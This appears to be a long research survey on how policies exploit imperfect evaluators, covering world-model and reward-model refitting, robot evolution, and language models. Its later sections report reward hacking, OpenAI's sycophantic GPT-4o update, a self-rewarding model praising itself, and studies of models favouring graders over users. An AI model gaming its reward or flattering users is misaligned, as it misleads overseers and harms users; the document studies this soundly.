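| No world-model training (starting policy) | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
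| 1,500 runs of the starting policy | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| 2,500 runs of the starting policy | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| 1,500 runs of the starting policy and 1,000 of the improved policy | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

An extra 1,000 runs added 1.7 percentage points when they came from the starting policy and 6.7 points when they came from the improved one. The improved policy's runs were more useful because it moved the arm differently, and the original world model had little data on the results. The starting policy's earlier runs had already covered most of what that policy did.

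The training curves show the same problem. Before the refit, the policy's success rate inside the world model could keep rising while its success rate in the benchmark's simulator lagged behind. After the refit, the two rates stayed closer together. The refit also mattered more than WoVR's other safeguard against accumulated errors, which is to start some imagined sequences partway through a task. Removing the partway starts lowered the average from 82.5% to 79.7%, while leaving out the newer data lowered it to 77.5%.

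### WoVR on physical robots

WoVR also improved policies on two physical robot arms, but these experiments did not include the refit. The table compares its success rates with those of WMPO, an earlier method for training robot policies inside a world model. Each rate covers three tasks, with 30 attempts per task.

| Robot arm | Starting policy | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika Panda | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
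| AgileX Piper | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

On the Panda, WoVR succeeded in 72 of 90 attempts and WMPO in 58, a difference that chance would rarely produce. On the Piper, WoVR succeeded 26 times and WMPO 17, which is much less conclusive. The Piper's position readings were noisier, and the starting policy often failed to release an object or left the gripper stuck in a box.

The researchers skipped the refit on the physical robots to save effort. Instead, they recorded the starting policy at several stages of its original training on demonstrations. On the Panda, for example, they used six versions saved between 25,000 and 50,000 training steps. These versions made different mistakes, so together they covered a wider range of movements than the final version alone. The results on the physical robots are good evidence for the rest of WoVR's design, but they don't show whether newer data would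 have helped further.

### Refitting throughout training on a robot

Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample*, repeatedly refitted a world model throughout training on a physical robot. A robot arm practised five tasks, including inserting a block into a matching hole and moving a ring from one peg to another, and a person sometimes stepped in to correct it. For each real run, the world model generated variations with slightly altered movements. The policy learned from both real and generated experience, with generated data limited to 30% of each training batch. The world model also trained on new real runs as they arrived.

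Training on real runs greatly improved the world model. To test it, the researchers replayed actions from held-out real runs in the model and compared the video it generated with the recordings. Their main measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a gain of 10 decibels means that the average squared error per pixel is ten times smaller.

| Training data for the world model | Peak signal-to-noise ratio |
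|---|---|
| General video only | 8.5 dB |
| Human demonstrations | 10.3 dB |
| Runs of the policy during training | 28.4 dB |
| Demonstrations and policy runs | 29.7 dB |

Adding policy runs to the demonstrations made the squared error nearly 90 times smaller. The demonstrations covered a narrow set of movements, while the policy's runs included failures and recoveries. Keeping the demonstrations alongside the newer runs gave a small further improvement.

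After training, the robot succeeded in 82% of attempts on average. A comparison policy trained only on real experience, with the same kind of human help, reached 56% and used more than twice as many training steps. Xue and colleagues did not test their method with a world model that stopped learning after the demonstrations, so the improvement could come partly from having any generated data at all. The rules that limited and balanced the generated data also helped. On the insertion task, WorldSample reached 95% in 10,000 steps with these rules, compared with 86% in 32,000 steps without them.

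### Covering more behaviour before training

Broad data can reduce the need for refitting, since the policy is less likely to behave in ways the world model's training data didn't cover. For *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected such data by letting a robot arm play without supervision. Given an image of the table, a model that processes images and text proposed tasks, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a general-purpose robot policy attempted them. Small changes in the wording of the instructions made the policy less predictable, which produced missed grasps, slips and collisions as well as successes. The system could run for up to eight hours without human help and collected 30 hours of data.

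A model trained on six hours of play predicted successful actions about as well as one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. Their errors on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference between images, were 0.082 and 0.084 respectively. The play-trained model was clearly better at predicting missed grasps, with an error of 0.066 compared with 0.080. The demonstration-trained model often generated a successful grasp where the real robot had missed.

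The researchers also used the world models to predict how well 18 policies would do on the real robot. The play-trained model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the real success rates. A third model, trained on recordings of people freely moving objects around with the robot, gave the least accurate predictions. Yin and colleagues suggest that variety in the data can even hurt if it doesn't resemble what policies do. Varied data therefore still have to include the kinds of mistakes a policy makes.

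A policy trained inside the demonstration-trained model learned to exploit cases where the model showed failures as successes, and its success rate on the real robot fell. Training inside the play-trained model raised real success by up to 65% on two tasks. The paper gives the baseline for this figure as the starting policy in one place and as training in the demonstration-trained model in another, so the comparison is unclear. The full play dataset was also five times as large as the demonstration dataset, which may account for some of the benefit.

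### Learning more from the same runs

A world model can also mispredict outcomes even when it has the right data. Most video world models learn by reducing error across the whole image, and the few pixels that show whether a gripper has closed around an object contribute little to that error. A generated video can therefore match the recording closely and still show the wrong outcome.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, changed the training objective to give such events more weight. Their world model starts from the first image of a recorded run and follows the recorded actions over several stages, building each prediction on the last. A second network, called a critic, then compares the generated sequence with the recording. It works on features from a frozen video model that capture how a scene changes more than how it looks. The critic D learns to make the difference

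average D(recorded sequence) − average D(generated sequence)

as large as possible, subject to a limit on how sharply its scores can change. The world model learns to make generated sequences score more highly. Because the critic sees several stages together, an object that drops during the lift can reveal that the earlier grasp had failed.

With this alignment, the world model ranked a successful sequence of actions above a failed one 85% of the time on simulated tasks, up from 71% without it. Its predictions also became more sensitive to new conditions. When the researchers moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the training data, a fixed policy's true success rate fell from 68% to 0%. The original world model predicted a fall from 60% to 36%, and the aligned one from 64% to 4%. On a second task, where the true rate fell only from 84% to 68%, the aligned model's prediction was again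 closer.

Liu and colleagues then trained policies for four tasks on a physical two-armed robot. For each task, both world models learned from the same 80 runs of the starting policy. Each resulting policy made 200 attempts in total.

| Policy | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 62 of 200 | 31% |
| Trained in the original world model | 78 of 200 | 39% |
| Trained in the aligned world model | 102 of 200 | 51% |

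A difference as large as the one between the two trained policies would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The number and source of the runs were the same, so the improvement came from how the model learned from them. This is stronger evidence about the real world than most results for refitting, but the world model stayed frozen while the policy trained. Liu and colleagues suggest alternating updates to the world model and policy as future work, since a longer training run could take the policy into situations those 80 recordings don't cover.

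A frozen evaluator doesn't always become less reliable as the policy improves, at least over a short run. A check on a single simulated task replayed the policy's imagined actions in the benchmark's simulator and measured how well the rewards matched the true outcomes, using a score that gives successes and failures equal weight. For the aligned model, agreement rose from 70% at the start to 86% after 50 rounds of policy training.

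### Four rounds of reward model training

Wolf and colleagues studied refitting for language models, using a gold reward model in place of human judges. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of their reward models had 70 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of the four rounds, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Most results cover eight repetitions of the whole process.

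At the end of the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, it became negative, falling below the level that marked an acceptable average. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances, however the researchers combined the old and new comparisons.

They trained reward models on all the comparisons so far, on the latest round only, or on a sample from all rounds that was the same size as one round. Using all the data worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling was only slightly better than using the latest round.

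These results help separate the benefit of newer data from the benefit of more data. The reward model that used only the latest comparisons had no more data in the fourth round than in the first, but its data came from a policy that had already trained against a reward model. Its better results therefore show the value of labeling the updated policy's outputs. Keeping all the data may have helped mostly by providing more comparisons, four times as many by the fourth round. When the amount stayed fixed, mixing in old data made little difference. Training on the latest round alone also produced no obvious cycling, although the earlier example shows how it could.

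Wolf and colleagues' experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy, so we can't tell from their results how much four smaller batches improve on one large one. WoVR's test with 2,500 runs provides this kind of control for world models.

Combining the reward models from different rounds did not work as well as combining their data. Ensembles of the smaller models did no better than the newest model. Averaging the models' parameters into a single model, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble, gave similar results.

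### Restarting the policy

Where the policy started each round mattered as much as the reward model. The most reliable version reset the policy to its original starting point every round, then trained it against the improved reward model. This discards what the policy has learned, including its exploits.

The alternative is to start each round from the previous round's final policy. When Wolf and colleagues did this with sampled data, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. When they sampled data the same way but restarted the policy each round, results improved every round.

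A corrected reward model can reinforce good answers only if the policy still produces some. Long training makes a policy's answers less varied, so by the time a refit exposes an exploit, the policy may produce few alternatives. The same problem occurs in evolution when a population converges on one behaviour and loses the variety that selection needs.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters:

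next starting point = (1 − η) · previous starting point + η · previous trained policy

With η = 0 the policy always restarts from the beginning, and with η = 1 it continues. Performance with intermediate values improved steadily over the four rounds and benefited from a larger reward model. However, intermediate values did not fix the runs with the worst overoptimisation, and by the fourth round they still performed worse than complete restarts.

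### What four rounds left behind

Each round brought the reward model's scores closer to the gold reward, but most of the improvement came by the third round. Every combination of methods still left some overoptimisation after the fourth round.

Average scores understate the error that remained after refitting. Wolf and colleagues also put the scores from the reward model and the gold model on a common scale and compared their full distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy fell as the policy approached the behaviour in the latest comparisons, then rose as further training moved the policy away from that behaviour. The rise was fastest in the first round but appeared in all four. Refitting had shifted the region where the reward model was reliable to follow the policy, but each new round of training could still move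 the policy outside it.

The conditions were also favourable, because the gold model gave consistent labels immediately, whereas people disagree with one another and take time. The experiment shows that repeated refitting can work with good labels, but not how many human comparisons it would take.

### Refitting at every step

*Cooper* refits its reward model at every training step on answers that a fixed rule has confirmed. The rule is a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and it often rejects a correct answer in an unusual format.

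On one test set, the program accepted 360 answers, of which 345 (96%) were correct. Its rejections were much less reliable, since it rejected 204 of the 549 correct answers. Cooper therefore relies on the program mainly to confirm the correct answer in each training pair. The program must also reject the incorrect answer, and the reward model is not trained on any problem without a valid pair.

The researchers compared Cooper with using a frozen copy of the same reward model and with using the program directly as the reward. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

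| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The 29.2% figure is the average of the five benchmark results for the policy trained against the frozen reward model; the paper prints 38.9%, which does not match those results. By either figure, this training made the policy much worse. After about 120 steps, its reward jumped to nearly the maximum while its accuracy on a separate test collapsed. With Cooper, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

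An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted this difference. Before training began, the reward model judged 89.4% of answers correctly on a standard test. Cooper's updated version stayed at about 89.7% throughout, so refitting hardly changed its general accuracy. Refitting did change how the model scored the answers the policy was producing, which the fixed test did not contain.

Cooper also worked without keeping old pairs, updating the reward model on only the current batch. One likely reason is that the reward model had already learned from 58,700 labelled answers, and small updates left most of this knowledge intact.

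Cooper's advantage over the program alone was only about half a percentage point for each model. Refitting rescued the reward model, but rewarding the policy directly with the same program was simpler and worked nearly as well. Cooper would be more useful where a program can confirm some good answers but can't score most of them.

### Refitting without new labels

The refits that helped most used the policy's behavior at the time, labeled with real results or the experiment's stand-in for them. Most also kept the older data, though Cooper shows that this isn't always necessary. Labels take the most resources to obtain, so it would be valuable to do without them.

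In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to refit the reward model on the current policy's answers with a method called R2M. At each step, R2M treats the policy's highest-scoring answer to a prompt as better than its lowest-scoring one and trains the reward model on that pair. It also gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing an answer. Training changes only a small added module and the final scoring layer, so the refit takes little compute.

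The table shows how often judges preferred the resulting policies' answers. The chat results come from an 8-billion-parameter model and are corrected for length. The summaries come from a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| More training on existing labels, then frozen | 31.5% | 66.3% |
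| Refitted on its own rankings | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M, with the policy's hidden states | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Refitting on the reward model's own rankings helped a little with chat but made the summaries worse. More training on existing labels had much the same effect, so the missing labels may not have caused the poor summaries. Adding the hidden states improved both chat and summaries. It also made the reward model more accurate on a separate set of labelled preferences, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the chat experiment. Before R2M had trained the added module, accuracy was only 69.2%, so the reward model had to learn how to use the new information.

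The hidden states evidently contain useful information about answer quality, but R2M cannot detect when a high-scoring answer is bad. If the policy produces an exploit that earns the top score in its group, R2M labels it as the better answer and trains the reward model to score it even higher. A single human comparison or exact check of that answer could reverse the label.

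## Training the policy against reality itself

A policy that trains only on real trials has no evaluator to exploit. But every candidate needs a real trial, including the many bad ones early in training that a simulator could have scored with very little computation. Roboticists have reduced the number of trials by starting the search close to something that works. For some language model tasks, a program can check results exactly, and so quickly that the number of trials hardly matters.

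### Evolution on the robot

In 1994, Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved a neural network that steered a Khepera robot around obstacles, testing every candidate on the robot itself. The run took 65 hours for 100 generations and about 8,000 evaluations, or roughly 30 seconds per evaluation. They later applied the same approach to a harder task in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, where the robot had to find a battery charger and keep returning to it. Evolution again took place entirely on the robot, without human intervention, and the network developed an internal map of its surroundings that nobody had designed.

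Nolfi and colleagues ran 30,000 evaluations in a simulator and then continued evolution on the robot for another 3,000. At 30 seconds each, 3,000 evaluations take about a day, while running all 33,000 on the robot would have taken more than eleven days. The evaluations on the robot let evolution correct behaviour that had depended on the simulator's errors.

Larger robots can't run thousands of trials as easily. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, used only 64 evaluations per run, each lasting up to a minute, to evolve both the gait and the leg lengths of a four-legged robot weighing 5.5 kg. This was enough because the controller already had much of the knowledge needed for walking built in. It lifted one leg at a time, moved each foot along a smooth path and calculated the joint angles needed to follow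 it. Evolution adjusted eight numbers that shaped this gait and two that set the leg lengths. The team also capped the theoretical speed at ten metres a minute to keep candidate gaits from damaging the robot. The robot also has a less structured controller, which the team used only in simulation because it needs many evaluations to produce a stable gait.

Evolution on hardware also adapts to changes that a simulator's designer might miss. When Nygaard and colleagues lowered the supply voltage from 14.8 to 12 volts, the motors lost about 20% of their speed and torque. Gaits that had evolved at the higher voltage became up to 38% slower and 17% less stable. Evolution at the lower voltage produced different gaits and leg lengths that performed about as well as the originals at low and moderate speeds.

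### Where the search starts

Koos and colleagues tested evolution on the robot with a budget of 20 trials, close to what their transferability approach used. It failed in the T-shaped maze but did well on the walking task, where a gait depended on only two numbers. A simple calculation suggests why. If a share p of all candidates would work and the search tries n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

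1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of candidates that work | 20 trials | 200 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 26% |

The walking task has two parameters and many good gaits, so it probably belongs near the top of the table. In the maze, few randomly generated controllers reach the junction and then turn the right way for both positions of the lamp. Evolution can do better than random sampling by building on partial successes, but only if some appear among its first few candidates.

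Koos and colleagues also tried starting from a controller that had evolved in simulation, and so had already learned something about the task. They used local search, which makes small changes to a controller on the robot and keeps the improvements. This did not fix controllers that had exploited the simulator. If a gait depends on feet that grip or slip unrealistically, most small variations of it do too, so local search doesn't make it work much better on the floor. The useful gaits may be in a different part of the search space.

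A last stage of training on the robot is therefore better suited to adjusting a behaviour that roughly works than to replacing one that doesn't. For example, Floreano's *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* reports that populations that had already evolved to return to the charger adapted very quickly to important changes in their environment.

### Choosing from a repertoire of gaits

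Simulation can also supply thousands of different starting points instead of one. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used this to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. Their method builds a repertoire of gaits in simulation, then uses a few real trials to choose among them.

The robot's gaits had 36 parameters, far too many to search on the robot. The researchers described each gait by the share of time each of the six legs spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gave 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait. An algorithm called MAP-Elites repeatedly made random changes to a stored gait, simulated the result and kept it if it was the fastest of its type so far. After 40 million simulated trials, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, it had a repertoire of about 13,000 gaits, each with a simulated speed.

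The simulated robot was undamaged, so its predictions became badly wrong when the real one lost a leg. The robot corrected them as it went. After each real trial, it compared the gait's real speed with its simulated speed and adjusted its predictions for similar gaits. After a single trial of gait x₁, the new prediction for gait x is approximately

predicted speed of x = E(x) + k(x, x₁) · [V(x₁) − E(x₁)]

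where E is the simulated speed, V is the real speed, and k measures the similarity of the two gaits on a scale from 0 to 1. Two gaits that differ by one step in the use of one leg have a similarity of about 0.75. If one gait keeps a leg on the ground all the time and the other never puts it down, the similarity is about 0.06, even if they use the other five legs identically.

Suppose gait A walks at 0.40 m/s in the simulator but only 0.04 m/s on the damaged robot, an error of −0.36 m/s. The table shows how the predictions for two other invented gaits then change.

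| Gait | Similarity to A | Simulated speed | Prediction after testing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, one step away in one leg | 0.75 | 0.39 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| C, which never uses that leg | 0.06 | 0.32 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

One failed trial largely rules out B, so the robot tries C next. It doesn't need to identify which leg is missing. The method also gives a small bonus to gaits whose predicted speed is uncertain, and it stops once a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed predicted for any gait.

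Cully and colleagues ran 240 experiments on the physical robot, 40 for each of six conditions. The table shows the median results for five of those conditions, compared with a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by trials |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
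| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

Across the four types of damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to find its new gait, while the undamaged robot needed three trials.

### Why a wrong simulator was good enough

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. This required too many trials for the physical robot, so they used a simulated one with a missing leg. The figures are median speeds.

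| Method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Random choice from the repertoire | 0.21 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Guided choice from the repertoire, ignoring simulated speeds | 0.20 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Guided search of all 36 parameters, with no repertoire | 0.04 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

Most of the benefit came from the repertoire. Even choosing gaits from it at random worked far better than searching without it. The simulator therefore helped mainly by removing the vast majority of gaits that would not work at all, which raised the share p of candidates that work. To do this, the simulator needs to be right about only some gaits in a varied collection. Testing an exploit from the repertoire uses up one real trial, and its failure lowers the predictions for similar gaits. In ordinary evolution, the same exploit could take over the population.

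Cully and colleagues' repertoire method also differs from the transferability approach, which steers evolution away from behaviours that the simulator predicts badly. Their method keeps those behaviours and corrects their scores. Cully and Mouret had earlier combined a repertoire with the transferability approach in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013). They used a few dozen short trials to favour transferable gaits while the repertoire was still evolving, and produced hundreds of controllers that together could take the robot in any direction.

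A repertoire is less reliable when it contains nothing close to the movement needed. Cully and colleagues also tested a robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, with 14 types of damage to its eight joints. In 12 of them, the arm came within 5 cm of the bin's centre in all 15 runs. In the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the movements it needed were too different from any in the repertoire.

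Kim, Coninx and Doncieux (2019), in *From exploration to control*, address this limit by letting the robot modify the movements it finds. If a throw misses its target, the robot uses similar throws in the repertoire to estimate how small changes in the movement would shift the landing point, then adjusts it to cancel the error. A physical Baxter arm typically needed only a few trials to throw a ball or move a joystick to the target. The correction is local, so the starting movement must already come reasonably close to the target.

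### Exact checks in place of reward models

In mathematics and code, developers of language models can often train directly on an exact check. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so for R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Programs compared final answers with known solutions and ran code against tests. DeepSeek's researchers write that they avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more compute and complicated the process.

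The developers still used reward models for general helpfulness, which no program can check exactly. They added this reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on it could lead to reward hacking. This finding comes from their experience rather than a controlled comparison. In controlled experiments with *Cooper*, training with the program alone improved the policy, while training with a frozen reward model made it much worse.

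As in the maze, the starting point matters because a check of the final answer gives no credit for a nearly correct solution, so the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only about a 1.6% chance of including a correct one. Reinforcement learning on exact checks therefore needs either a model that already solves some of the problems or easier problems.

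An exact check may also cover only part of the task, as Arunkumar and colleagues' decision-only verifier did. For example, unit tests may miss a bug, and the policy can then exploit this by writing incorrect code that passes them.

### Spending the same trials on a world model

When real trials are scarce, using them to train a world model can produce a better policy than training on them directly. *WoVR* compared the two approaches with 2,500 real runs for each of four sets of ten simulated tasks. Direct training used all the runs to update the policy, with the group-based method common for language models. WMPO used them to fit a world model once, and WoVR kept 1,000 of them to refit its world model. The table shows average success rates for policies first trained on either one demonstration per task or the full set of demonstrations.

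| Use of the 2,500 runs | Started from one demonstration | Started from all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Direct training | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| World model fitted once (WMPO) | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| Refitted world model (WoVR) | 69.5% | 96.0% |

From the weaker starting policy, direct training gained 4.1 percentage points and WoVR gained 29.0. On the longest tasks, direct training raised success from 13.8% to 14.6%, while WoVR raised it to 35.8%. WMPO did not improve on the starting policy on those tasks, so a world model does not always make better use of the runs.

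The method used for direct training learns from runs of the current policy and then needs new ones, so 250 runs per task allow few updates. A world model can learn from the same runs repeatedly and then generate as many imagined runs as the policy needs. Some reinforcement learning methods reuse old runs without a world model. They generally need fewer trials but can be less stable. The comparison did not include one of these methods, so it probably overstates the world model's advantage over the best direct training.

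The "real" runs in this comparison took place in the benchmark's simulator, and the experiments on physical arms included no direct training. The closest evidence from physical robots is the *WorldSample* result described earlier, in which adding generated experience to real runs produced a better policy.

The result also depends on how many trials the budget allows. With enough trials, direct training should eventually catch up, because model errors don't limit it. Where an exact check takes almost no compute, as in mathematics, a learned evaluator adds little. Robot runs take time and supervision, so a good world model can be worth using despite its errors.

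### Measurements and ratings can be wrong too

Even in a real trial, the training algorithm relies on measurements. Cully and colleagues' robot used a depth camera to estimate how far it had walked. When damage made the robot flip over, the software sometimes recorded it as having travelled several metres forwards or backwards. Without a correction, a gait that flipped the robot could have looked like the fastest in the repertoire, so the researchers counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero.

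Feedback from users has a similar weakness, even though it comes from the people the system is meant to serve. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer at the time, not whether it was true or good for them. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a policy can exploit this difference. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

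OpenAI believes that the new reward based on users' ratings, together with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company also suspects that the model's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. This is the developer's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effects of the changes, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

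OpenAI's tests before release partly shared the fault in the training reward. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and measured their ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used the model. If people tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well on these measures, as it does in training. Testing with more users would have made the results more precise without exposing the problem. Some expert testers had doubts, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

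OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be closer to what matters, but it takes longer to measure and is still a proxy for whether the model helps people. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

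## Where the comparison with robot simulators breaks down

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the unreliability of language agents is another instance of the reality gap, though researchers often treat it as a new problem. They recommend that developers adopt the remedies roboticists already have. Their argument works well for an agent's inputs and tools, but less well when the evaluator is a person or another language model, because the policy can then influence, resemble or anticipate its evaluator.

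### The case for the comparison

Liu and colleagues describe robots and language agents with the same mathematical framework, the Markov decision process. It divides a task into what the policy observes, which actions it can take, how the world changes after each action (the transition), and what reward follows. The training environment can differ from the real one in any of these four parts.

| Element | Gap for a robot | Gap for a language agent | Remedy from robotics |
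|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Real cameras are noisier than simulated ones | Users make typing errors or write in another language | Randomise the inputs |
| Action | Motors respond late or inexactly | Several tools have overlapping functions | Add noise and delays to actions |
| Transition | Real friction or mass differs | Tools time out or return incomplete data | Randomise the dynamics, or learn a correction from real data |
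| Reward | The simulated reward omits part of the goal | The reward counts accuracy but ignores delays and fees | Refine the reward with a little real data |

Liu and colleagues' main example concerns observation. Agents usually train on requests in English, and the tools they call take English values. When a user writes in Chinese, an agent may choose the right tool but fill in a value in Chinese, which the tool can't use. In a study of multilingual tool calls that they cite, switching from English to Chinese raised GPT-5's error rate from 13.5% to 28.5% and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5% to 46.5%. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although they had presumably seen much less Igbo text, so poor knowledge of the language can't be the whole explanation.

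The example shows that such gaps exist, but not that the robotics remedies close them. The earlier experiment with randomised tools gives the remedies some support, since varied training made the agent more accurate under disturbance. In both cases, however, a program can check whether the tool call was right. The reward gap in Liu and colleagues' scheme is also fairly simple, because the score leaves out known costs, whereas a learned evaluator can be wrong in ways nobody has listed.

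### Human judgement is hard to measure against

No instrument measures the quality of medical advice or an essay the way a tape measure gives the distance a robot walked. Anyone can also see whether the robot fell. Such physical measurements sometimes fail, as they did when the damaged six-legged robot flipped over, but the engineers could recognise the error and correct for it.

Collecting more labels reduces random human errors, but it makes a majority vote less accurate when each labeller is more likely to pick the worse answer. If each labeller independently picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, a majority vote among 11 is right 92% of the time, and larger panels do better still. If the worse answer is instead so persuasive that each labeller picks the better one only 40% of the time, a panel of 11 is right 25% of the time, and a panel of 101 only 2%.

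Training for approval can turn the first situation into the second, because it reinforces anything that wins approval, including a confident tone that hides a mistake. Optimising an answer can make its reader a worse judge of it, whereas a simulator's floor stays the same however much the gait is optimised. Wang and colleagues describe a related weakness in evaluators that compress many qualities into one score. Such an evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score, and a hurried reader may confuse them too.

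Studies that use a larger model as the gold reward avoid this difficulty without solving it. If the gold model and the reward model both score flattery too highly, a more flattering policy will score as an improvement on both.

This difference weakens every remedy that learns from real trials. Refitting a reward model on biased labels reproduces the bias, and a map of the reward model's errors would miss any that its human checkers also make. Developers can restrict the policy's behaviour or randomise its training conditions without labels, but they still need some labels to decide how much to restrict or randomise.

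The difficulty depends on the task, so the comparison can be partly defended. An exact check of a mathematical result is more reliable than most measurements of a robot. People also judge better with more time or expertise, and some expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update that users had preferred. This defense is convincing for mathematics and much of programming, but less so for advice whose consequences appear months later or never become clear.

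### The evaluator may resemble the policy

People write the equations in a physics engine, while an evolved controller often starts with random connection strengths, so the engine's errors have no particular relation to the behaviours the controller tries first. A language model policy, however, may have learned from much of the same text as its judge, or may be the same model. Answers that the judge overrates can then be common in the policy's output from the start, so finding them takes little search. Wang and colleagues point out that when AI judges replace human labellers, the policy learns from another model's approximation of human preferences, including that model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

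*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports a small experiment on the extreme case, in which one model is both policy and evaluator. The experiment trained Qwen3.5-2B for 600 steps on prompts that were mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. The rating reply earned reward only for containing a valid number, so training did not directly encourage high ratings. The ratings were often high even before training, when the model gave a number in 71 of 248 replies and 42 of those numbers were 9.

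Zhong ran the training 60 times, with the same prompts in the same order, and the resulting models differed widely. Some produced claims of human-like feelings, one produced hyphenated nonsense, and one answered prompts with "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10", apparently self-praise to raise its rating. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it had no outside measure of quality, but it suggests that when the evaluator changes along with the policy's parameters, the starting model may not determine which exploit emerges.

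Averaging several judges is less effective when they resemble the policy and one another. Varying a single judge's instructions is also less effective. A KL penalty is less useful too, because the starting policy may already produce the answers the judge overrates. Testing against reality still works as well, provided the labels come from people or an exact check.

Robot simulators can also share errors, since two physics engines may simplify friction in the same way. Developers of language models can make the evaluator less like the policy by using a model from another family or a program that compares answers with the correct one. Experiments that trained one model to write and verify its own solutions showed that resemblance also has benefits. This difference is therefore one of degree, and it is largest when the only available evaluator is another language model.

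### The policy may represent its grader

A policy can exploit an evaluator without containing any information about it. The simulated Khepera that turned exactly ninety degrees could complete its circuit because the simulation lacked noise, but it had no representation of that fact. A capable language model, however, has been trained on text about graders and tests, and can use this information to work out what will earn a high score.

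In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking, which they define as representing the grader and acting on what the grader seems to reward. The behaviour is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions give the same answers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

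The researchers therefore created a conflict between the two. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and papers which stated, for example, that graders preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy trained on documents that stated the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when only the grader prefers them − rate when only users prefer them

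A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users. The preferences need to conflict because, in early trials with only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), checks the method on three models, each trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The researchers then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour trended upward during the run, while gaps between the other parties changed little.

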